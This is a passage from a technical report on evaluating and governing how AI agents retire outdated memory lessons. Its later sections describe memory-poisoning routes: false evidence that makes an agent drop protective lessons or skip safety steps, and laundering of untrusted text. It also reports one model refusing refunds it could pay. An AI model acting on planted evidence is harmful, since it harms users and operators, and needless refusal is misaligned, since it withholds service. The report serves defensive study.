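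Precautions against rare accidents need a different reward. If running the cleanup script during the backup causes an accident once in 200 runs, eight attempts that ignore lesson D and do so have a 96% chance of all avoiding an accident. Each attempt saves ten minutes, so training would usually teach the agent to drop the precaution. In a simulator, the developer knows the true risk and can penalize every run that takes it by the average loss of 150 minutes, whether or not an accident happens.

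The training mix contains a far higher share of stale lessons than most agents will meet in practice, which could make a trained agent too suspicious. Suppose the agent notices something that is ten times as likely when a lesson is stale as when it still applies. If 20% of lessons are stale, as in training, this evidence raises the probability that the lesson is stale to 71%. If only 2% are stale, it raises the probability to 17%, which may justify checking the lesson but not retiring it. The developer could therefore finish training with a realistic share of stale lessons, or use the agent's own records to set the final threshold, as SKILL.nb does.

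## Testing whether an agent retires the right lessons

A developer who trains an agent to judge its lessons, or sets a threshold for retiring them, needs to know whether the agent's judgment has improved. The average success rate is a poor guide because an agent can score well by ignoring its memory, or because nothing changed during the test. An average can also mask a large drop after a change. In StaleWorld, Ren and Zhang's test with silent changes, an agent with ordinary retrieval memory succeeded in 48.6% of runs overall, but its success rate was 76.7% before the change and 20.5% after it.

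Success on a task doesn't show that memory helped, either. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) traced how agents used individual memories. A memory helped in 383 attempts, but 89 of them still failed, and in 260 the agent had solved the task in all four of its runs without memory. A memory did harm in 16 other attempts, 5 of which succeeded.

Research on concept drift has the same problem. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (Komorniczak, 2026) cites a study by Bifet in which a program that relearned everything at fixed intervals was more accurate than every drift detector tested. An agent could similarly score well by throwing out all its lessons every week. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that better performance is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a detector found a real change.

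### Scoring each lesson

To measure an agent's judgment directly, the tester has to know which lessons are stale and when each became stale. *When Memory Lies* (2026) does this for agents that remember a map. An entry is stale if it records a square as safe when it is now dangerous, or the reverse, so a program can score every entry. Between 9% and 14% of entries were stale, depending on the type of change.

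Suppose an agent has 100 lessons, 10 of them stale. Its detector flags 80% of stale lessons and 5% of sound ones (the false-alarm rate). The table shows the expected result if the agent retires every flagged lesson.

| | Retired | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound | 4.5 | 85.5 | 90 |
| Total | 12.5 | 87.5 | 100 |

The two stale lessons that the agent keeps are *missed retirements*. The 4.5 false retirements are only 5% of the sound lessons but 36% of everything the agent retires. If only two of the 100 lessons were stale and the agent's error rates stayed the same, 75% of its retirements would be false. Overall accuracy hides these errors. The agent judges 93.5 of the 100 lessons correctly, but an agent that never retired anything would judge 90 correctly.

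If the agent reviews its lessons every month, and each review has an independent 5% chance of wrongly retiring any given sound lesson, only about 54% of the sound lessons will still be in use after a year.

Komorniczak notes that average detection delay usually counts only the changes that a detector caught. A detector that retires two stale lessons after three uses each and misses the other eight has an average delay of three uses. One that retires all ten after eight uses each has a longer average delay but is far more useful. A tester should therefore report missed retirements alongside the delay. The average also depends on which changes the test includes. *PreCoMem* (2026), which measures delay in turns of conversation, leaves out changes where the system hadn't retrieved the outdated belief, so its figure reflects how fast the system reacts after retrieving the belief.

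A test should also bring back an old regime, as LongBusBench does with bus traffic. The tester can count the uses between the regime's return and when the agent restores its old lesson, then compare that count with the number of uses a new agent needs to learn the lesson. The tester should also report the effort spent on checks, retests and relearning, and the time wasted by stale lessons like B, about running test files one at a time.

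### Choosing a no-memory baseline

How much an outdated memory hurts an agent, compared with having no memory, depends heavily on what the agent can do without it. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) measured this loss separately from how often a model acts on an outdated value. In one set of tasks, such as booking the user's "usual airline", the model needed the stored fact. An 8-billion-parameter model followed an outdated note every time, but scored only 37 percentage points lower than with no note, because without the note it could only guess among three options.

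In another set, the prompt always contained the current value, so the model was right every time without memory. It ignored a plain outdated note, but when Hu and Ramachandran made the note look newer and more plausible than the current value, the model followed it every time and its accuracy fell from 100% to zero. The model had relied just as completely on the outdated note in the earlier set, but the harm was almost three times as large in this one.

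*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends running both versions of the agent on the same tasks, in the same order where possible, and comparing their results on each task. If the agent with memory gets only tasks for which it has a relevant record, any difference in results may come from the tasks rather than the memory.

The effect of removing a lesson can also depend on its position in the prompt. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without one memory while keeping the surrounding text the same. Even with that control, moving the added memory changed the answer in 8 of 12 pilot cases. A tester should therefore keep the position fixed or average over several positions.

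### The difference-in-differences method

An agent's success can change during a test for reasons other than stale lessons, such as improvement with practice. *Difference-in-differences* removes this effect by running the same tasks in a second world where nothing changes.

Let a be the agent's success rate at the start, g its gain from practice, and d the effect of the change. In the changed world, success goes from a to a + g + d, a difference of g + d. In the unchanged world, it goes from a to a + g, a difference of g. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves d:

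d = (after − before in the changed world) − (after − before in the unchanged world)

Ren and Zhang calculated this for each of 700 tasks and averaged the results. The table shows success rates in percent over three runs before and three runs after the change. They calculated the estimates before rounding.

| Memory | Changed world, before | Changed world, after | Unchanged world, before | Unchanged world, after | Estimate of d |
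|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 68.9 | 73.0 | 72.4 | −2.8 |
| Plain retrieval | 78.4 | 18.4 | 78.6 | 83.4 | −64.8 |
| Certificates | 74.2 | 70.6 | 74.6 | 80.7 | −9.7 |

For plain retrieval, the calculation is (18.4 − 78.4) − (83.4 − 78.6) = −60.0 − 4.8 = −64.8. This calculation changes the result most for certificates, the stored checks that the agent runs before it uses a note. With certificates, success fell by 3.6 points in the changed world, about as much as it did without memory. But it rose by 6.1 points in the unchanged world, so the change lowered success by 9.7 points.

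The estimate alone can't measure an agent's judgment. The agent without memory has the smallest loss in the table because it had no lessons for the change to invalidate, and an agent that ignored its memory would have an equally small loss. By this measure, certificates look worse than no memory, even though the agent succeeded more often with them in both worlds. The loss without memory also suggests that the change made the tasks slightly harder. Subtracting those 2.8 points from the loss with plain retrieval leaves about 62 points that came from having the memory.

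The method assumes that, without the change, the agent's success would have moved by the same amount in both worlds. This is plausible in StaleWorld because the worlds start as copies and the agent gets the same tasks, model and budget in each. Before the change, the figures for the two worlds differ by less than one point, which is consistent with chance. The assumption would fail if the two runs shared a memory, because the agent in the unchanged world would then receive lessons learned after the change in the other. The assumption would also be doubtful if a company compared two teams' agents and only one team had switched to a new model that month.

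### Changing data that shouldn't matter

An agent can do well in both worlds by dropping its lessons whenever anything changes. To detect this, the tester needs a third world where only irrelevant data change. Retiring a lesson because of those changes is a false retirement.

An agent's success rate may not reveal that it is rejecting memories that still apply. In their simulation of checking costs, Ren and Zhang also compared a narrow check, on only the facts an answer depended on, with a broad check on the whole state of the world. When answers depended on a handful of records, the broad check wrongly rejected memories 41.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the narrow one. Both led to the right answer at least 99.9% of the time, because the agent solved a task afresh whenever it rejected a memory. But the broad check cost 9.95 units per task, compared with 6.24 for the narrow one.

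The tester also has to confirm that the supposedly irrelevant changes don't alter the right answer. Ren and Zhang recalculated it in all 1,356 of these worlds and found that it never changed. But when they combined background changes with relevant ones, the background changes affected the right action in 40 of 678 tasks, so without recalculating they would have marked correct behavior as wrong.

### What MERIT measures

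*MERIT*, Mishra and Mishra's benchmark, gives agents tasks in customer support, computer operations and personal assistance. It adds outdated records to the agents' memory at a known rate and measures how much their success rate falls. At a rate of 0.3, an agent with both a fact store and a search over past records lost 25 percentage points. An agent with only the fact store lost 20 points, but that drop could be due to chance, given how many comparisons the researchers made.

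Mishra and Mishra also planned to measure whether agents check a memory before acting on it, but left that analysis for later work. Their tasks give an agent little chance to check. To ensure the tasks require memory, a program confirms that the agent can't get the needed fact from its tools. MERIT therefore measures the damage from stale records better than it measures an agent's ability to detect them.

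MERIT includes a control that is useful for any test of this kind. It gives the agent a full transcript of earlier sessions, so missing information can't explain a failure. In customer-support tasks where the user had revised a fact, three models succeeded every time with the transcript, but Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only 75% of the time. It quoted the right refund amounts, then declined to pay without a supervisor's approval because the only evidence for the amounts was its own messages repeating what the user had said. A tester who saw only the success rate would have mistaken this for a memory failure.

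### Separating stale memories from lost and confused ones

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested how ten memory systems decline over 50 sessions. Their benchmark, AgingBench, measures four kinds of loss:

- *Compression*: the share of facts that are no longer in memory at the end.
- *Interference*: the drop in accuracy on facts that are still in memory, as similar entries accumulate.
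- *Revision*: the share of changed facts for which the agent gives an old value.
- *Maintenance*: the extra facts lost when developers replace the model that manages the memory.

Only revision loss counts as staleness here. An agent that quotes the wrong budget may be using last year's figure or another client's, and retiring old entries fixes only the outdated figure. The table shows four of the systems, all using the model GPT-6-luna.

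| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (searches the raw history) | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| MemoryOS (keeps and searches all past exchanges) | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Consolidating (rewrites one short memory) | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Self-managed (the model keeps its own notes) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

A test that counted only stale answers would have ranked the consolidating memory first of the ten systems with this model, because it gave an old value for only 4% of changed facts. But by the end it had lost 97% of the facts that AgingBench checked for compression.

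To find where a failure began, Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions under three conditions. The system first answers normally, then with the relevant entries from its own memory supplied by a perfect search, and finally with the original evidence. If accuracy is 50%, 70% and 95%, poor search accounts for 20 points of lost accuracy, poorly written memory entries for 25, and the model's use of the evidence for the remaining 5.

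### When the right memory isn't enough

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) uses 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. On the 468 facts reserved for the final test, ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

Murshed then compared two memory systems that returned the same first result for every question. One had removed old versions of each fact, while the other kept them lower in its list of five results. Both systems scored 98.9% on a common measure, how often the first result is current. But when Qwen2.5-14B answered from all five results, it was right 98.3% of the time with the first system and 32.7% with the second. Showing the model the year of each statement eliminated the gap. Removing old facts therefore matters most when a memory has no reliable dates.

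Ding and colleagues recommend scoring both an agent's answers and how its stored state changes and recovers. Murshed's tests of existing systems show why both are necessary, since they found a failure that inspecting the store alone would have missed. On a sample of 150 facts, Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced statements as invalid, but its default search didn't use the marks and put the current fact first only 34.7% of the time. Using the marks raised the figure to 83.3%.

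ERASE, which edits stored facts as new ones arrive, had the opposite problem. With Qwen2.5-14B making the decisions, it deleted facts about people and organizations that the new statement didn't mention. The results no longer included any version of 13.3% of the facts.

### Whether the results carry over to lessons

The main tests differ in how an agent can find out that something has changed and in how the loss of a valid memory would show up.

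| Test | How the agent can learn of a change | Sign that it lost a valid memory |
|---|---|---|
| MERIT | A user revises a fact | Failures on facts that nobody revised |
| AgingBench | A later session gives a new value | Facts missing from memory at the end |
| StaleBench | A new statement enters memory | No version of a fact among the results |
| StaleWorld | The agent queries the apps | Checks that fail after irrelevant changes |

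In the first three tests, the agent receives the new information without having to look for it. An agent that keeps the newest statement on each subject could do well in them and still miss every silent change, such as the reassignment of Ana's number.

Artificial timelines are hard to avoid, because a tester can't measure delay without knowing when each change happened, and Komorniczak notes that real data seldom include those dates. Software upgrades are a good compromise. When El Hattami and colleagues moved tasks between versions of GitLab, the changes were real and had known dates. But each upgrade was a single, sudden change, so the test couldn't show how an agent handles gradual or returning changes.

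A more basic problem is that StaleBench, AgingBench and MERIT's questions about revisions test facts rather than lessons. A program can recognize the wrong answer that a stale fact produces, but an agent that follows lesson B still gets correct test results after a long wait. Cao's method of specifying in advance what an agent would do if it followed outdated advice also suits lessons. For lesson B, the sign would be a test run that takes twenty minutes on a machine where a parallel run takes two minutes.

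When no program can recognize the mistake, testers often use a language model as a judge. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) had judges from two model families classify failures. The judges agreed on whether a failure came from outdated information, but hardly at all on how it happened, and human annotators tended to blame outdated information less often than the judges did. Such judges may therefore be good enough to count stale answers, but not to decide which part of a memory system needs repair.

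Results can also depend on the model or run. In one part of MERIT, the same agent with the same search-based memory succeeded 45%, 90% and 75% of the time in three repetitions. *MemDelta* (2026) recommends repeating comparisons with several answering models. If the ranking of two memory systems reverses when only the answering model changes, the result isn't evidence that either is better.

### Checking an agent in use

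A test before deployment can't cover every change the agent will meet, so a developer should keep testing the agent while it is in use. One method is to plant stale lessons in a test copy of the system, for example by reactivating lessons that the agent retired months ago after a confirmed change. The developer should also plant some sound lessons, because otherwise an agent that rejects anything unfamiliar would pass. The planted lessons should resemble ordinary ones, unlike the false memories in GitHub's test, which were easy to catch. Small samples can reveal only large problems, because if the agent catches 24 of 30 stale lessons, its true rate is probably between 63% and 91%.

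Another method is to run a random share of real tasks without memory. Suppose memory raises the success rate from 70% to 80%, and the agent does 5% of its tasks without memory. The developer would need about 170 runs without memory for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 100 tasks a day, collecting them would take about five weeks. Some stale lessons would show up much sooner. An agent without lesson B would probably use the parallel test runner by default, and a single two-minute run would be a strong hint that the lesson is out of date.

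Random runs can't show which of many lessons is at fault, and some lessons rarely come up at all. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, point out that removing a memory the search never retrieves changes nothing, so the memory looks useless even if it isn't. In one benchmark, the search never retrieved 54% of the memories that the questions required. To address this, they reserve a few places in the model's input for memories chosen at random. With two places, 90 tasks and 32 memories, each memory gets five or six trials if the developer spreads them evenly.

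This raised the chance of ranking a needed memory above an unneeded one from 54% to 66% (guessing would give 50%). That is too weak a basis for retiring a lesson, but it could help a developer choose which lessons to examine. If the draw included archived lessons, the agent could also discover that it had retired a sound one.

In all of these trials, including the no-memory runs, the developer should leave precautions in place. Otherwise the agent would run without lessons like D, the warning about the cleanup script.

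## Who may retire a lesson, and how the process can be abused

If an agent retires lessons when evidence contradicts them, false evidence can make it retire a good one. An attacker can therefore try to remove a protective lesson as well as plant a harmful one. Removal may be harder to notice, because it leaves no suspicious entry for someone to find when they inspect the memory.

### How false evidence reaches a lesson

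An attacker can plant false information in an agent's memory without direct access to it. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes false information that arrives through ordinary channels, such as a web page, a tool's output or notes that several agents share. Nothing looks wrong at the time, and the agent acts on the information in a later session. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) considers false records that make an agent skip a safety step because it believes the step is already done. An agent could similarly ignore Lesson D, "Don't run the cleanup script during the nightly backup," if it wrongly believed that someone had repaired the script.

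Distorted results can have the same effect. Many systems keep the memories that accompany success. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who can corrupt the measure of success can therefore influence which memories survive, even without writing to the memory store. Protective lessons can also disappear without an attacker. A lesson such as "do not execute user-provided code without sandboxing" seldom helps to finish a task, so a system that selects for task success may gradually drop it. A person then has to restore it, because the agent has no record of it. Lin and colleagues note that there is little research on direct attacks of this kind, so nobody knows how often they would succeed. GitHub's test with planted memories measured whether agents reject false lessons, so it doesn't show whether false evidence makes them give up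 true ones.

### Learned lessons and imposed rules

An agent follows *imposed rules*, set by its users or developers, as well as its own lessons. Suppose a shop owner tells its customer-service agent to get a manager's approval for every refund above $500. A year later, the manager has approved all 60 requests, and the agent has evidence that the rule only wastes time.

If the agent had learned this practice from experience, it could compare the new evidence with the old and retire the lesson. But it may not know why the owner imposed the rule. An insurer might require it, in which case the 60 approvals are irrelevant, or the owner might want protection against the agent's own mistakes. If the agent could retire the rule on its own judgment, the rule wouldn't limit that judgment, and anyone who could fool the agent could remove the rule. The agent should therefore report the evidence and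 the rule's drawbacks to the owner, and keep following the rule until the owner decides.

This requires the agent to know which entries are rules, and memory systems can lose that information. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites work in which models writing memories recorded permissions that nobody had granted, even without an attacker.

An agent can also lose rules when its software summarizes a long session to save space. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested this with seven models. They never broke a rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, while they could see its full text, but they broke the rules 30% of the time after the session was summarized. Putting the rules back after each summary prevented every violation. In a smaller test, violations rose by 45 percentage points when the rule was a memory entry, but didn't rise when it was in the system message,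 the developer's standing instructions, which the software left intact. Developers should therefore keep imposed rules outside the memory that the agent edits.

One objection is that imposed rules go stale too, and protecting them makes this worse. If the refund rule names Maria as the approver and Maria leaves the company, the agent will send its requests and reports to someone who never answers. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related failure, in which an assistant relies on an earlier refusal and keeps refusing a collaborator who has since regained access to a project.

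Each rule should have a named owner, a substitute and a review date. If the date passes without a review, the rule should stay in force while the agent contacts the substitute. Otherwise an attacker could remove a rule by blocking the review reminder sent to its owner. Reviewing 300 rules once a year at five minutes each takes 25 hours, but owners can reduce this by letting rules that would do little harm if lost, such as formatting preferences, expire automatically.

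### Recording where evidence came from

A simple defense is to tell the agent where a memory came from. AAIF, which hosts a conference on AI agents, describes tests by Shub Argha of Arcade.dev. In those tests, warning agents that stored text came from another agent cut one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. But the agent still decides whether to rely on the text.

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) gives the decision to a separate program, which labels each memory by the channel it came through. Anything the agent derives from untrusted text stays untrusted, even after the agent rewrites it in its own words. Without this rule, a summary of a web page can look like the agent's own knowledge, a problem Louck calls *laundering*.

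With no defense, laundered memories led to harmful actions, such as payments to the wrong account, 68% of the time in tests on eight models. A filter that judged memories by their content did no better. With origin labels, none of the attacks succeeded, and the agents could still carry out every legitimate action that had enough trusted support. Louck didn't test the retirement of lessons, but a developer could treat retirement as an action and apply the same check. The protection depends on correct labels, so an attacker who controls a trusted channel can still supply false evidence.

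Origin labels also make it harder to use true information from untrusted sources. When Louck removed the option to confirm such information through trusted sources, task success fell from 96% to 77%. Lesson B tells a coding agent to run its tests one file at a time, and a stranger's forum post might be the first sign that the parallel runner works again. The agent can treat the post as a reason to try the runner, but not as proof that someone has repaired it.

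### Requiring two independent sources

Louck's program allows an action based on untrusted memory only if at least two independent trusted sources support it or the user approves that particular action. Applying this rule to retirement lowers the risk of retiring a lesson that still applies, but lengthens the delay in detecting one that no longer does.

Suppose the agent checks two sources each week for news about lesson D: the cleanup script's release notes, and a compatibility list from the company that makes the backup software. While the danger remains, each source wrongly indicates in 2% of weeks that it has gone. Once the danger has gone, each source correctly indicates this in 50% of weeks. If the agent relies on one source, the chance of a false retirement within a year is

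1 − 0.98⁵² = 65%,

and the average delay is 1/0.5 = 2 weeks. If it requires both sources to agree in the same week, the chance of a false retirement is

1 − (1 − 0.02²)⁵² = 2%,

and the average delay is 1/0.5² = 4 weeks. The table adds three variations.

| Evidence required | False retirement within a year | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 65% | 2 weeks |
| Two independent sources in the same week | 2% | 4 weeks |
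| Two independent sources within four weeks | 12% | 2.7 weeks |
| Two sources in the same week, with half of each one's errors in common | 41% | 4 weeks |
| Two sources, one of which copies the other | 65% | 2 weeks |

If the backup company copies its list from the release notes, the second source adds no protection. Even if only half of each source's errors have a common cause, most of the protection is lost. These figures cover accidental errors, but an attacker who controls the common cause can make both sources wrong at any time.

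Louck tested this weakness by letting an attacker control some of the trusted sources. When Louck required two sources, an attacker who controlled only one always failed. When the attacker controlled two sources from the same domain, such as two services from one company, a simple count let 67% of attacks through, but counting each domain only once stopped them all. An attacker who controlled two independent sources also got 67% of attacks through, until Louck required a third source.

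A second language model isn't necessarily an independent source. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) found that replacing an agent's own grades with those of a stronger model, or one from a different family, did not automatically repair its memory. Two models that read the same false release note could easily make the same mistake. Running the new script in a sandbox provides more independent evidence.

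Many lessons may have no second source. When there is none, Louck's program asks the user, but how often this would happen in practice is unknown.

### Stricter proof, staged retirement and approval

Retiring a lesson should require more proof when a mistake could do more harm. Louck recommends two sources for routine actions that the agent can reverse, more for irreversible ones such as large payments, and direct user approval for the most serious. Lesson D belongs near the top of this scale, especially since a long run without accidents is weak evidence about a rare danger. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a memory system that makes a similar distinction when it stores lessons. It can keep an uncertain lesson from a failed task as a warning, but not as a procedure to follow.

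If retiring a precaution requires stricter proof, more stale precautions stay in use. Attackers also have a reason to disguise harmful lessons as precautions. For example, "Never install security updates" sounds cautious, and it would be hard to remove from a system that protected every warning. A lesson should therefore get this protection only if it comes from a trusted source.

Retiring a lesson in stages allows time for false evidence to be discovered. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) proposes testing a new lesson temporarily before committing it to memory. The tests cover the cases the lesson is meant for, cases at the edge of its scope, and archived cases. An agent could similarly retire a lesson by first marking it as doubtful while still following it, then testing its removal in a sandbox, then suspending it for a few low-risk tasks, and only then archiving it.

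If the stages take three weeks and a coding agent runs its tests 50 times a week, keeping lesson B during that delay wastes 45 hours. The agent can skip most of the stages for lesson B because retiring it by mistake would do little harm.

*Rollback* restores a lesson if the evidence against it turns out to be false. The agent needs a record of the evidence behind each retirement so it can find every other lesson it retired because of the same report. The record has to be precise. The long-term memory security survey describes LinEra, a system that erases everything derived from a deleted source. Deleting 1% of the turns in a set of conversations erased 73.0% of the derived memories when a model had summarized whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had summarized four turns at a time. With similarly coarse records, an agent that discovered one false report might restore many lessons it had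 retired for good reasons.

Restoring lesson D wouldn't bring back customer records that the script destroyed in the meantime. Ding and colleagues add that rollback can cause new harm. An agent that restarts from a saved state may word a payment request slightly differently, and the payment service may treat it as new and pay twice. Rollback can also revive permissions that someone has since withdrawn, unless the system applies current access rules to the restored memory.

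Human approval helps most when the person sees the original evidence, because a summary by a misled agent will repeat the mistake. Each approval should apply only once and to one lesson, as in Louck's program, where approval of a payment covers a specific recipient and amount. People who approve dozens of retirements a week may stop reading the requests, so the agent should ask only about imposed rules and lessons that prevent severe harm.

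### The Stability and Safety Governed Memory framework

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a framework that combines several of these defenses in a layer of software between the agent and its memory. When the agent writes to memory, the software rejects entries that contradict a protected set of core facts. When the agent reads, the software checks each memory's source, its freshness and whether the current user may see it. The system can also correct or roll back the working memory using a permanent log of raw observations.

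Lam and colleagues didn't test the framework but left three hypotheses for later experiments: that the checks limit the gradual distortion of memories, that access control reduces leaks between users, and that checking for contradictions slows down writing to memory. They also sketched a proof that if each rewrite adds an error of at most ε and the system corrects its memory from the log every N steps, the error stays within roughly N·ε instead of growing indefinitely. The proof assumes that the correction works, but a log that contains false evidence could bring errors back into memory.

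The framework gives protective lessons little defense against removal. In its formal version, the write check only decides what to add, so retiring a lesson never triggers it. The system archives or removes memories when their freshness score falls below a threshold. The score is

w = exp( −(t/η)^κ ),

where t is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the memory, and η and κ control how quickly the score falls. With η at 90 days and κ at 1, a precaution that the agent last used a year ago scores 0.017, so almost any threshold would remove it.

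The check for contradictions also works better for facts than for lessons. The false statement "the cleanup script now waits for the backup" doesn't logically contradict the instruction in lesson D, so the agent could store it and then act on it. Lam and colleagues acknowledge the opposite risk, that strict checks may stop an agent from accepting real changes, such as a user's new address. They call this *knowledge ossification* and say that distinguishing real changes from gradual distortion is an open problem.

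### How rarely memory research covers governance

The June 2026 survey by Ding and colleagues suggests that few existing systems could support these defenses. Of the 435 works it covers, 72 deal with what allows a stored item to influence an action, 88 with auditing and 27 with rollback. None reports how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeds or what resources it takes. However, the share of works that touch on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

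These counts are estimates from a selected set of works. However, most of the search rounds targeted governance and related topics, so the imbalance probably isn't due to a lack of searching. The 27 works on rollback include systems that can only restore their own memory, and few can undo an effect on the outside world.

Ding and colleagues also note that many plain-text memories have no way to mark an entry as superseded, so an agent can retire an obsolete entry only by deleting it. Even then, copies may survive in summaries and search indexes. In a small pilot, they tested whether memory systems met 15 obligations, such as recording a deletion or blocking a task after someone withdrew permission for it. Three systems that stored the full text of events met seven each, and two that extracted facts met four and three. A program with explicit records of permissions, conflicts and deletions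 met all 15, but the researchers had built it to follow the test's rules.

A system with no memory met none of the obligations but passed every check for leaks and other forbidden behavior, so a test for leaks alone would have ranked it first. Performance tests can also mislead. In its first experiments, *HEAMS* (2026), a framework for evaluating agent memory, found that performance scores don't necessarily predict how well a system protects privacy and security or lets users control what it stores.
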